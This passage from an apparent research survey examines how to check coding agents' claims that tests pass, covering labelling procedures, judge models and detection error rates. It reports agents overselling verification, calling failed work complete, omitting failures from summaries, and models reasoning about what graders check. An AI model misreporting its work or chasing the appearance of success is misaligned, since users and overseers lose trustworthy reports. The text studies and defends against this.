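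| The installed copy from before the edit | "240 passed in 359.84s" | 0 |

Nothing in the second row looks wrong. All 240 tests ran after the last edit, and both the text and the status are accurate for the code that pytest loaded. The same problem can also cause a false failure. If the agent adds a test for the new rounding, that test fails even if the edit is correct, and the agent may start rewriting correct code.

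If an edit doesn't change the result of a test it should affect, that strongly suggests Python is loading a different copy of the code. Printing `billing.__file__` from inside a test shows which copy Python has loaded. Installing the project with `pip install -e .` usually prevents the problem, because Python then loads the code from the source folder.

### Tying a result to a version

A hash, the kind of fingerprint that Gao uses to identify the final source, can show whether a result belongs to the delivered version, because in practice any change to the files gives a different hash. The harness computes the hash before and after the test run and saves it with the command and the result. When the agent hands over its work, the harness computes the hash again:

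| Before the run | After the run | At delivery | What "240 passed" applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `7c1e` | `7c1e` | `7c1e` | The delivered version |
| `7c1e` | `7c1e` | `b902` | An earlier version |
| `7c1e` | `b902` | `b902` | Possibly a mixture of two versions |

A Git commit ID is also a hash, but it doesn't cover uncommitted edits. A source hash, too, covers only the files it includes. In the case of the installed copy, the source hash would match because the source didn't change after the run, even though pytest had tested other code. To catch that, the record would have to include a hash of the files that Python loaded. Changes to a database or a library need separate records.

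### Correct code without renewed evidence

Information can also go out of date while the source stays the same. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with changes in the middle of a task. It saves an agent's session partway through and continues it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change. In one of its 12 kinds of change, a source of evidence about the task starts returning results for an earlier state. The agent has to get current evidence before it edits anything, solve the task, edit only the files it may change, and check the state again after its last edit.

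In one such case, the task was to add joblib to a list of dependencies that scikit-learn prints. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that the source was returning outdated results and switched it back to current ones. It then added joblib and ran the available tests, but it never queried the source again. The run passed the task's own checks but failed the check for fresh evidence.

The case shows that code can be correct even when evidence is missing, and that restoring access to evidence is different from reading it. The agent ran tests after its edit, so this is not an example of an outdated test run. The case also doesn't show that the agent made a false claim. The change doesn't fully explain the failure, because the undisturbed continuation failed too and the patch touched files outside the permitted scope.

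All 17 systems in the benchmark scored zero on this kind of change. But a system normally earns credit only if it passes every check in both continuations, so a zero can include runs in which the agent did gather new evidence and failed for another reason.

A further experiment covering all 12 kinds of change suggests that old results in the conversation are part of the problem. Huang and colleagues first notified five systems of the change, then added a way to refresh their view of the workspace, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. The last step brought the largest gain for four of the five systems. Together, the three steps raised scores by six to nine percentage points, to between 11% and 18%.

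## Telling the cases apart from the record of a session

When an agent writes "all tests pass", a person or a program can check the claim against the trace. The procedure in this section does that and returns one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Full pass | Every test in the required check passed on the delivered version |
| Partial pass | Some of those tests passed in a run that finished, and the others did not run |
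| Failure | At least one test failed on the delivered version |
| No verdict | The agent started tests but received no result that applies to the delivered version |
| No run | The trace contains no command that starts any of the required tests |

The label describes what the agent had grounds to claim at the time, so it depends only on text that reached the model before the claim. If a background run ends in three failures four minutes after the agent's report, the label is still "no verdict", even though the code is broken.

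```
label(trace, claim):
    required = the tests in the required check
    runs = commands before the claim that start any of those tests
    if there are no runs: return "no run"

    passed = empty set
    for each run:
        if the code changed after the run started: skip this run
        result = output and exit status that the model received before
                 the claim, including later reads of a background job
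        if result shows a failed test,
           or an unmasked exit status that means failed tests:
            return "failure"
        if result lacks final counts, or the run ended early:
            skip this run
        add the tests that passed to passed

    if passed contains every required test: return "full pass"
    if passed contains at least one: return "partial pass"
    return "no verdict"

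then compare the claim's wording with the label and with passed
```

The required check has to come from the user, the project's instructions or its automated checks. If the checker took it from the agent's own command, the 18 pricing tests would become the required check, and any selection of tests would count as complete.

Searching for the word "pytest" does not reliably find the commands that run tests. The command `grep pytest README.md` contains the word but runs no tests, while `make test` may run the whole suite without containing it. The result of a background job usually appears in a later call, so the checker has to follow the task ID, session number or log file name to find it.

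A test run counts as finished if it printed its final counts and there is no sign that it stopped early, such as pytest's exit status 2. A masked exit status can't show whether the run finished, but the output may still contain the final counts.

The passes also have to add up to the 240 tests in the required check. The checker needs to get that total from another source, such as an earlier full run or `pytest --collect-only`, which lists the tests without running them. Without the total, it can't tell that `pytest test_pricing.py` ran only some of the required tests. Skipped tests don't count as passes, so "210 passed, 30 skipped" is a partial pass unless the project accepts those skips.

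Shell commands such as `git checkout` or a code formatter can also change the code, so looking only for calls to the editing tool will miss some changes. Comparing hashes of the source is more reliable.

Because the procedure adds up passes from several runs, an agent can test the suite in four groups and get a full pass, provided it edits nothing between runs. An agent that gets 237 passes, corrects `statements.py` and reruns only the three failed tests gets a partial pass covering those three tests. If a test fails and then passes on unchanged code, the procedure returns "failure", and somebody should find out why the result changed.

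### The labels for the billing project

Applied to the billing project, the procedure gives these labels:

| Trace | What the model received before its claim | Label | The most it could accurately report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run after the last edit | "240 passed in 359.84s", exit status 0 | Full pass | All 240 tests pass |
| Background job with an unread log | "48213", exit status 0 | No verdict | The suite is running, and there is no result yet |
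| Timeout after 80 tests | 80 dots and a timeout message | No verdict | 80 of 240 tests passed before the run stopped |
| `pytest -k pricing` | "18 passed, 222 deselected", exit status 0 | Partial pass | 18 tests pass, and 222 have not run |
| Full run piped into `tail -n 5` | "3 failed, 237 passed", exit status 0 | Failure | Three tests fail |
| Full run with its output discarded | "Tests finished", exit status 0 | No verdict | The suite ran, but its result is unknown |
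| Full run, then an edit to `statements.py` | "240 passed", then confirmation of the edit | No verdict | All 240 tests passed before the last edit |
| No test command | Nothing about tests | No run | The tests have not run |

Four of these traces get the label "no verdict". The agent should wait for the background job to finish in one, raise the time limit after the timeout in another, and rerun the suite in the other two. A useful checker therefore returns the reason along with the label.

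The label alone doesn't show whether the agent misreported anything. "All tests pass" is accurate only in the first row, but every sentence in the last column would be an honest report. Vague claims such as "tested and working" are harder to check because they don't specify a scope. A user would probably take that phrase to mean the required check passed, so the checker should read it the same way.

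### A trace that nobody can settle

Sometimes the trace lacks the one piece of text that matters:

| Step | What the agent does | What the saved trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits `pricing.py` | Confirmation of the edit |
| 2 | Runs `pytest > /tmp/test.log 2>&1; git status --short` with a ten-minute limit | "M pricing.py", exit status 0, a running time of 361 seconds |
| 3 | Runs `tail -n 5 /tmp/test.log` | A note that the output was not saved |
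| 4 | Reports: "I ran the full suite, and all 240 tests pass." | The message |

The agent ran the right command, waited for it to finish and read the last lines of the log, but the log was lost with the sandbox. The saved trace would look the same whether those lines contained "240 passed" or "3 failed, 237 passed". The exit status comes from `git`, and the suite takes about six minutes either way, so neither the status nor the run time shows whether the tests passed.

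The procedure returns "no verdict" here, but the agent may well have had one, so the checker should mark the claim as unresolved rather than unfounded. Rerunning the suite on the delivered version would help. If three tests fail, the agent most likely saw those failures and misreported them. If all 240 pass, the claim was true, although the rerun can't show what the agent read.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Even with the admissions, they could not classify 56 of the claims, because the records did not establish the state of the work.

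A fuller record would show which case the example is. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a harness that keeps a journal outside the agent's workspace. Each entry contains the command, exit code, full output and file changes. The model can't edit these entries, and because the harness writes them call by call, they survive if the agent stops or crashes.

### Gao's evidence record

For Gao, an item of evidence has five parts, written (h, c, p, o, w). The run of 18 pricing tests would give this record:

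| Part | Meaning | In the 18-test run |
|---|---|---|
| h | Digest of the source code | `7c1e` |
| c | The selected check | `pytest -k pricing` |
| p | The phase that the run reached, such as startup or the test itself | All 18 tests ran |
| o | The operation that the result concerns | Rounding prices |
| w | The witness, meaning the recorded event that supports the result | "18 passed, 222 deselected", exit status 0 |

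The labelling procedure uses the source, the check, the phase and part of the witness. It doesn't determine whether the witness came from the right operation. That was the problem in Gao's Django example, where ordinary writes triggered the flush the test checked for.

The phase matters because an agent's own edit can stop the test runner before any test begins. In one of Gao's repair runs, Qwen3-Coder-30B was editing pytest, which also ran the tests. While working on the mode of an object called `EncodedFile`, the model also changed a neighbouring function that pytest uses at startup, deleting its return value. pytest then crashed when it started, and all four checks ended without a verdict. The agent did not claim to have finished.

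Gao then undid the two parts of the edit separately to see what the crash had hidden:

| Version of the code | Check for the requested fix | Three control checks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's edit | No verdict | No verdict |
| Return value restored | Failed | Passed |
| Only the mode restored | No verdict | No verdict |

Once pytest could start, the tests showed that the requested fix didn't work and that the three controls were fine. Counting the crash as four failed tests would have been wrong for the controls, and ignoring it would have missed a serious fault in the edit. "No verdict" is the right label for the tests in the crashed run, and the crash needs its own line in the report.

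Gao also tested how well language models interpret records of checks. This held-out study used two models and 16 checks from nine groups of tasks. The models received complete or incomplete records, with or without the text of the issue, which gave 128 assigned outputs. Of these, 122 contained a verdict, and all of those verdicts were right.

But only 95 of the 128 outputs got both the facts and the scope right. Sixteen misreported facts, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the records supported. If Gao had graded only the delivered verdicts, the models would have had a perfect score. In the billing project, a checker might make such an error by correctly reporting a "pass" for the 18 pricing tests and then saying that the whole suite is fine. A checker should therefore return the command and the counts it relied on, so that a person can catch such mistakes.

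These studies are small. The repair runs used two fairly small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2 24B, on 31 tasks that Gao selected because they suited the question. The held-out study reused the same 16 checks under several conditions. The results show that such errors occur, but not how common they are.

### What fixed rules miss

A program can do much of the labelling with fixed rules, such as patterns for test commands and summary lines. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a checker for *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, which studies agents that test more than a task requires. It counts a command as a test run only if the output contains results and shows no sign that the run failed to start, such as a missing file or a collection error. It ignores test commands that appear only inside an `echo`, counts each pass through a loop, and doesn't accept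 a `-k` selection in place of the full target.

Two members of the research team who had not written the rules labelled 294 runs without seeing the checker's verdicts. They judged, among other things, whether the agent had completed the task, including any test that the instruction required:

| Instruction | Runs | Rightly called complete | Wrongly called complete | Complete but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
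| States the required test | 228 | 213 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves the testing to the agent | 66 | 45 | 11 | 6 |

The rules worked very well when the required check was explicit. When it wasn't, 11 of the runs that the checker marked complete, about a fifth, were not. Nine of those 11 came from tasks in which the agent had to edit a list. Without a stated test, the checker marked such a task complete once the edit was in place, but the annotators may have expected a test run as well. The tasks were also simple, so the rules would probably do worse on the varied commands of ordinary projects.

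Luo and colleagues accept a run whose output goes to a file if the exit status is 0 or 1, and they apply the same rule to `pytest | tee test.log`, which copies the output to a file. The rule is good enough for counting runs, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the tests passed, because without `pipefail` the status comes from `tee`, not `pytest`.

Test programs can also return misleading results. Gao describes a case in which turning on a reporting option in Catch2, a C++ test framework, changed the exit status after an unexpected exception from 1 to 0. In another case, a helper script needed npm to start the tests. On a machine without npm, it ran no tests but could still end with a message that all tests were clean.

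Rules are least reliable for interpreting unfamiliar output. In a session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks the style and formatting of code, and kept only the lines containing "Checked". This left one line, which gave the number of files checked and ended with "No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print the "Checked" line even when it has found errors, and a later run did find a formatting error. A rule would catch this mistake only if its author knew that Biome can do this.

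### What judge models miss

A judge model can interpret unfamiliar output and consider how a user would read a claim. Yang and colleagues built a judge called FaithDetector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of errors that agents commonly make in their reports. It received each report with the record of the work before it, and looked for claims that the record contradicted or did not support. The researchers compared it with the same model given only the request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?":

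| Judge | Share of its flags that were right | Share of unfaithful claims that it found |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Simple request | 78.8% | 59.7% |

The test covered 2,356 claims about all kinds of coding work, taken from 409 reports. Detailed instructions seem to help a great deal, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the list of errors from the effects of other differences between the two set-ups. The researchers also warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors the detector makes.

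One of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. An agent had reported that `npm install` generated `package-lock.json`. The file was absent before the command, and the installation succeeded. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, but the annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. A judge this strict might also flag an agent for not confirming a test count that is already clear from the output.

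Judge models can also miss false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judges on customer-service sessions in which an agent had either completed the task or falsely claimed to have done so. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task. Sessions that ended in confident language got higher completion scores whether or not the agent had completed the task. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Coding traces also contain different evidence, so the results may not apply to them.

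A judge can appear to detect faults that its input doesn't reveal. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a judge only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of those runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often because its input was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the originals from the flag rate on the faulty runs, which gives zero here. A judge assessing "all tests pass" without the tool results would have the same problem.

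Judges can disagree just because their rubrics define verification differently. The rubric in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a narrow check as verification of the property it checks, and even accepts a deliberate look at a finished file. The 18 pricing tests are verification under that rubric, but a partial pass under the five conditions for full verification.

Human readers change their judgments too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 13 confirmed over-claims, compared with 15 provisional flags, and one confirmation that was reversed on a later reading.

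### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 2% of sessions contain a false verification claim, which is close to the 1.8% rate of severe overselling in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Suppose also that a checker flags 90% of those sessions (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). In 10,000 sessions, the results would be:

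| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No false claim | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or about 27%. In general, if p is the share of sessions with a false claim, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

When false claims are rare, the share of flags that are right depends mostly on how often the checker flags honest sessions. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because the 490 false alarms would remain and only 29% of flags would be right. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 98 and make 65% of flags right.

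The share of FaithDetector's flags that are correct also depends on how common unfaithful claims are. Its published figures imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful and that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful and its error rates stayed the same, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 91% to about 44%.

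Advani found a similar trade-off with a simple detector that looks at the words in a session. False successes made up about 7% of the customer-service sessions that had ended in either a real or a false success:

| Share of sessions flagged | Share of flags that were right | Share of false successes found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 51% |
| 10% | 50% | 72% |
| 20% | 31% | 89% |

These error rates can be acceptable if a person reviews each flag, but they would do a lot of damage if the detector automatically rejected an agent's work.

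Letting fixed rules settle the clear cases and sending only the rest to a judge can reduce false alarms. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) uses this design to look for security faults. Its rules return a verdict only when they find positive evidence. Otherwise they return "uncertain", and a judge model reviews only those traces. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) also starts with mechanical checks, such as whether a tool call exists and in what order events occurred. Claims that need interpretation go to a model that receives the claim and the cited evidence without the earlier conversation, so a confident tone elsewhere in the session should be less likely to influence the result.

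In the example with 10,000 sessions, suppose rules correctly cleared 80% of the 9,800 sessions without a false claim and none of the 200 with one. That would leave the judge 1,960 sessions without a false claim and all 200 with one. At the same error rates, it would raise 98 false alarms and 180 correct flags, so 65% of its flags would be right. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the sessions that rules can't settle are also harder for a judge.

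The same arithmetic affects estimates of how often agents make false claims. A researcher who simply counted flags in the example would report 6.7% instead of 2%. If the checker's error rates are known, the true share is

(flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which here is 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. But small errors in the specificity change the answer a great deal. If the checker really had a specificity of 93.3% instead of 95%, it would flag 6.7% of sessions even if no agent had made a false claim.

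## How often agents claim verification they do not have, and why

The most useful counts of false verification claims come from ordinary work, because researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, is one of the few studies that provide such a count. Transluce had a judge model read about 8,600 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a growing public dataset of sessions by open-source developers, and from its own work with coding agents.

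The study measures what it calls overselling. An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the trace supports, although the agent had the accurate picture in its tool results or its own reasoning. The judge found this far more often in the public sessions:

| Collection | Sessions | Severe | Not severe | Any overselling |
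|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sessions | 4,788 | 1.8% | 32.9% | 34.7% |
| Transluce's own sessions | 3,627 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 5.7% |

A case is severe if it had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live, or if the misstatement was flagrant, as when an agent reads a failing test and reports success. Other cases can be quite mild. In one, an agent restored a missing navigation link and listed it under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The link was probably there, since the agent had written the code and the deployment had succeeded. Transluce counts the session as overselling but calls it a close decision.

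One misleading claim is enough for a session to count, even if the agent corrects it later, so long sessions have more chances to count. *SWE-chat* contains about 6,000 sessions and 63,000 user prompts, or 10.5 prompts per session. If every session had that length, and each response had the same independent chance p of containing a misleading claim, then

1 − (1 − p)^10.5 = 0.347,

which makes p about 4%. The true share of responses is probably higher, because sessions differ in length and misleading claims are likely to cluster in some of them. Still, overselling in a third of sessions is very different from overselling in a third of reports.

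These figures also cover much more than tests. They include cases where an agent oversold a deployment, a web page or documentation, and the severe cases include reviews that an agent declared passed before they had finished. Transluce does not report how many sessions involved a false claim about tests.

The figures also do not describe agents in general, because Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for about 78% of the public sessions. The rate was 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (37 sessions) and 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 (46 sessions), but these are small samples, and users gave the models different tasks. Differences in tasks, models or users may also explain the sixfold gap between the two collections.

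### How Transluce built and applied its rubric

Claude Fable drafted the rubric from a short description and some annotated sessions, and the researchers rewrote it by hand where necessary. They then ran it on 100 random sessions, inspected the severe flags and compared the results with a small set they had labelled themselves. Next, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case against each severe flag and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

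Most of this checking was meant to prevent false alarms among the severe cases, so the totals are less certain than the 1.8%. The study reports no error rates for the judge. With the rates assumed earlier for 10,000 sessions (90% sensitivity and 95% specificity), the corrected total for the public sessions would be 35%, almost the same as before. But the total for Transluce's own sessions would fall from 5.7% to 0.8%, because false alarms could account for most of a rate that low.

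The rubric has a rule for background jobs. If an agent reports what a job's output contained, the judge checks whether the agent ever opened that output, and a notice of completion with exit code 0 is no substitute. Another rule concerns hedges, which excuse a claim only if they name the specific gap. Applied to the billing project, the rules would give these results:

| What the agent did | What it reported | Overselling? |
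|---|---|---|
| Ran the suite in the background and never opened the output | "All 240 tests pass" | Yes |
| Ran the 18 pricing tests | "All tests pass" | Yes |
| Ran the 18 pricing tests | "The 18 pricing tests pass, and the others have not run" | No |
| Ran no tests | "Everything works. Let me know if you hit any issues" | Yes |
| Ran no tests | "I have not run the tests" | No |

In the half of the study on bypassed review, an agent may run a few tests to investigate a failure, but treating those tests as equivalent to the required check counts as weakening the review. Agents often argued that the tests they left out covered unrelated files or had failed before, but they seldom confirmed the earlier failures.

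Transluce also gives an example of an honest report. A user pasted in a failing automated check and asked the agent to repair a configuration file and run the suite. The agent made the change, ran the ten tests at issue and then ran the wider suite. It reported that all 256 tests passed and that eight integration tests were "deselected as expected". The counts matched the output, "256 passed, 8 deselected". The agent had used the same command as the project's automated checks, so the run covered the required check even though it left out eight tests.

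The judge probably missed some overselling, because omissions are hard to detect. It has to search the whole session to notice that an agent called a change ready to merge without starting a required review. For the same reason, Transluce did not try to measure laziness, although its researchers saw agents that could easily have done more to check their claims. The researchers also couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered, because they didn't have the full codebase.

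### Agents that check their work and miss the fault

Agents rarely skip checking altogether, at least on short command-line tasks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* compares ten agents' checks of their own work with the actual state of that work. The researchers used judge models to find the point in each session where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the session's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader, which showed whether the solution was right before the agent began checking it.

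| Measure | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent tried to check | 99.53% | 98.05% to 100% |
| Attempted checks that gave a usable result | 99.36% | |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92% to 71.52% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.65% | 85.47% to 98.69% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 86.75% to 93.11% |
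| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% | |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65% to 75.68% |

In fewer than 1% of attempts, a check gave no usable result because it failed to run, timed out or ended when the session did, so interrupted runs were a minor problem in these tasks. They may be much more common in projects like the billing program, where the test suite takes longer than the default time limit.

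The most striking figure is that only about half of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct. This depends on how many were correct to begin with. If c is that share, the share of passed solutions that are correct is

0.9025c / (0.9025c + 0.3857(1 − c)),

where 0.3857 is the share of wrong solutions in which the check found no error. Setting this equal to 0.5152 gives a c of about 31%. For 1,000 solutions, the averages therefore correspond to roughly these numbers:

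| | Passed the agent's check | Showed an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 282 | 30 | 312 |
| Wrong | 265 | 423 | 688 |
| Total | 547 | 453 | 1,000 |

When a solution passed the checks, the chance that it was right rose from 31% to 52%. If 90% of the first solutions had been right, 95% of those that passed the same checks would have been correct. The same checks would therefore look far more reliable on easy tasks.

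The study also shows that training can improve what happens after the first solution. The researchers let a smaller model produce a solution, had a stronger one take over to check and repair it, and trained the smaller model on the stronger one's part of the sessions that ended in a solved task. Across three Qwen3.5 models, the share of solved tasks was 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points higher than for the untrained versions, and 4.49 to 8.61 points higher than for versions trained on the stronger model's complete sessions. The experiment measured solved tasks, so it can't show whether the trained models also reported their checks more honestly.

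An agent can truthfully report that its checks passed when its code is wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes 13 confirmed over-claims, in which the agent's final message reported the work complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The agents in this study always ran their tests where the record could show it. Eleven of the over-claims came from the main experiment, all from Codex CLI in repositories that contained a page of coding rules. One rule required an extra identifier on requests that a client might send twice. Codex CLI applied this rule to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned, wrote tests that supplied the identifier, and correctly reported that they passed. The hidden tests never supplied the identifier, so most of them failed.

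Those 11 messages are also not all independent, because they come from four repositories, and in each one the later steps inherited the mistake from the first. Without the rules, Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests and made no over-claims in the main experiment.

### Completion reports on failed work

On long tasks, agents often declare failed work complete. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. They labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports. The failed steps ended as follows:

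| How the agent ended a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported the step complete and named no failing check or missing feature | 52% |
| Named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway | 26% |
| Gave no final report | 19% |
| Gave the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

Agents gave the same kind of clean report on 73% of the steps that passed. Clean reports are weak evidence of success, because 57% of the steps that had them still failed, compared with 65% of all steps. They were stronger evidence from some models than from others. For Claude Opus 5.5, 26% of the steps with a clean report failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%.

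The clean reports may contain few false statements about tests. According to Zeng and colleagues, agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a web page layout project, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but calculated the size of some elements incorrectly. Only two public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. The model could have truthfully reported that all the tests it ran had passed, even though the step was not complete.

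### Anthropic's tests of honest summaries

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an experiment that measures how a model reports on work separately from how it tests that work. The model receives the record of a coding session that did not fully succeed, perhaps because tests fail or a requested feature is missing. A user then asks for a summary without asking about problems, and sometimes praises the work. Opus 4.8 left out the important events in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

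In this test, the failures are in the text that the model has just received, so an unfinished run or a hidden exit status can't explain an omission. But Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions are shorter than many in which the problem appears in practice, and that they don't consist of the model's own work. The result is also no longer current, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade in July 2026.

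Two commentaries give second-hand accounts of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes 886 sessions of everyday internal use and six recurring patterns of failure. For example, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

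The two accounts could both be right. A summary test starts after the work is over, so it can't detect a model that never ran the check.

### Why these rates cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average these results into one rate of false claims, but they count different things. Imagine two agents in the billing project. The first runs only the 18 pricing tests on the edit that breaks three others, then writes that the task is complete and all 240 tests pass. The second runs all 240 tests on the delivered version, sees them pass and reports exactly that. It also calls the task complete, but it has misunderstood the new rounding rule, and most of the hidden tests fail. Suppose that the researchers grade the first agent with the project's own 240 tests:

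| What a study counts | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | Yes | No |
| A wrong solution that passes the agent's own check | Yes | Yes |
| A completion claim when fewer than half of the hidden tests pass | No | Yes |
| A failed step that the agent reports as complete | Yes | Yes |

Only the first agent claimed verification that it did not have. Of the four measures, only Transluce's classifies both agents correctly. The threshold in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* misclassifies both for this purpose, because it was designed to compare reports with hidden tests, not with the agent's own runs.

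The studies also use different denominators. Transluce divides by all sessions, Zeng and colleagues divide by failed steps, and *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* divides by wrong solutions. An agent that makes more mistakes contributes more cases to the last two, even if it reports each mistake in the same way. When a study compares claims with traces, the records may confirm or refute too few claims to give a precise rate. The ImpasseBench audit, for example, left possible rates from 0.30% to 99.35%.

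Measuring how often agents make false test claims in everyday use would take a random sample of sessions, a required check for each session and a count of the individual claims. Transluce's study comes closest, but its sample is not random and it does not count claims about tests separately.

### Misread output and missing results

An agent may report a false pass because it misread the output. Gao's experiment with records of finished checks showed that language models make such errors. In some sessions the agent reads the output correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that saw "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the value because the previous release's code also produced it, and stopped with more than three hours left.

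False passes can outnumber false failures in final reports even when an agent's mistakes are honest and unbiased. Suppose an agent misreads 2% of its test results, equally often in each direction. If it mistakes a pass for a failure, it looks for the bug, reruns the test and discovers the mistake, but if it mistakes a failure for a pass, it stops and writes its report. Nearly all the errors that remain are therefore false passes. To detect bias, researchers would have to compare how the agent interprets each result when it first receives it.

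Missing results are a different problem, because an agent can't report an exit status or log that the harness never returned. But missing information can't explain much of the 34.7% if the judge properly applied Transluce's rubric, which excludes cases where an accurate report would have required knowledge that the agent plainly lacked. Mehtiyev and colleagues also observed that when test commands ran no tests, the agents nearly always noticed and ran real ones later.

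Missing information explains why an agent doesn't know whether the tests passed, but not why it says they did. An agent without a test result can still write that it has none, and most of the agents in ImpasseBench did so after they lost their sandbox. The exception is when the harness returns something false, such as "Command completed" for a command that is still running.

### Lost context

In a long session, an agent may lose track of what it ran because the harness may have shortened the conversation to fit the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). If the shortened version keeps "tests pass" but drops "18 selected", the agent's final report can be wrong even if every earlier message was right.

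*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, gives some support for a link with session length. Greenblatt, who drew mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, found that the models often left parts of large tasks undone and then claimed to have finished, typically late in the context window. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of space. Opus 4.6 has room for a million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the problem tended to start at around 500,000 to 700,000.

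This pattern may have a cause other than forgetting. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't, so the information was still available. Greenblatt suggests that the models may have learned to wrap up before the harness shortens the conversation, because running out of space could ruin a task during training.

Anthropic's summary test also weakens the case that forgetting is a general cause. Mythos Preview left out important events in 27.6% of cases even though the sessions were relatively short. Long sessions may make false reports more common, but false reports also occur in shorter ones. Researchers could measure the effect by giving a model the same session with and without a shortened history and comparing its final reports.

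### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Greenblatt favours an explanation based on training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a task is hard to check, the grader may overlook missing work. A confident report can then score better than one that admits the gap, and over many tasks the model learns to make its work look finished.

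Greenblatt calls the resulting tendency apparent-success-seeking. It fits how models mostly skipped the harder parts of a task, where failure is less obvious, and how they responded to reviewers. When another AI pointed out that something was missing, the model often called the missing part future work or blamed a nonexistent time limit, but it conceded much more readily to a human user.

Some evidence of such reasoning comes from training, where Anthropic found early versions of Opus 4.8 speculating about graders in tasks that mentioned none. One version, tasked with scheduling a social media post, listed what "the grader probably checks" while deciding what to include. Anthropic considers this concerning because it implies that the model at that stage put appearing to succeed ahead of actually succeeding.

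Opus 4.8 is, however, evidence against a simple version of the argument. Anthropic saw no clear cases of this reasoning in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its success than earlier models. Speculation about graders evidently doesn't have to lead to dishonest reports. Greenblatt's evidence is informal and comes largely from one person's use of a few models on unusually difficult tasks, and Redwood Research presents the account of the models' motivation as speculative. Greenblatt also estimated a chance of about 70% that the problem would shrink greatly within a year for tasks like those in the post.

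One could test the training explanation directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. The grader would read only the final message for one copy and compare that message with the trace for the other. If the first copy then made more false claims on new tasks, the reward would be the likely cause. Without such an experiment, the explanation remains unproven, though it is plausible and fits several observations that the other explanations don't.

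### Telling an error from a knowing misstatement

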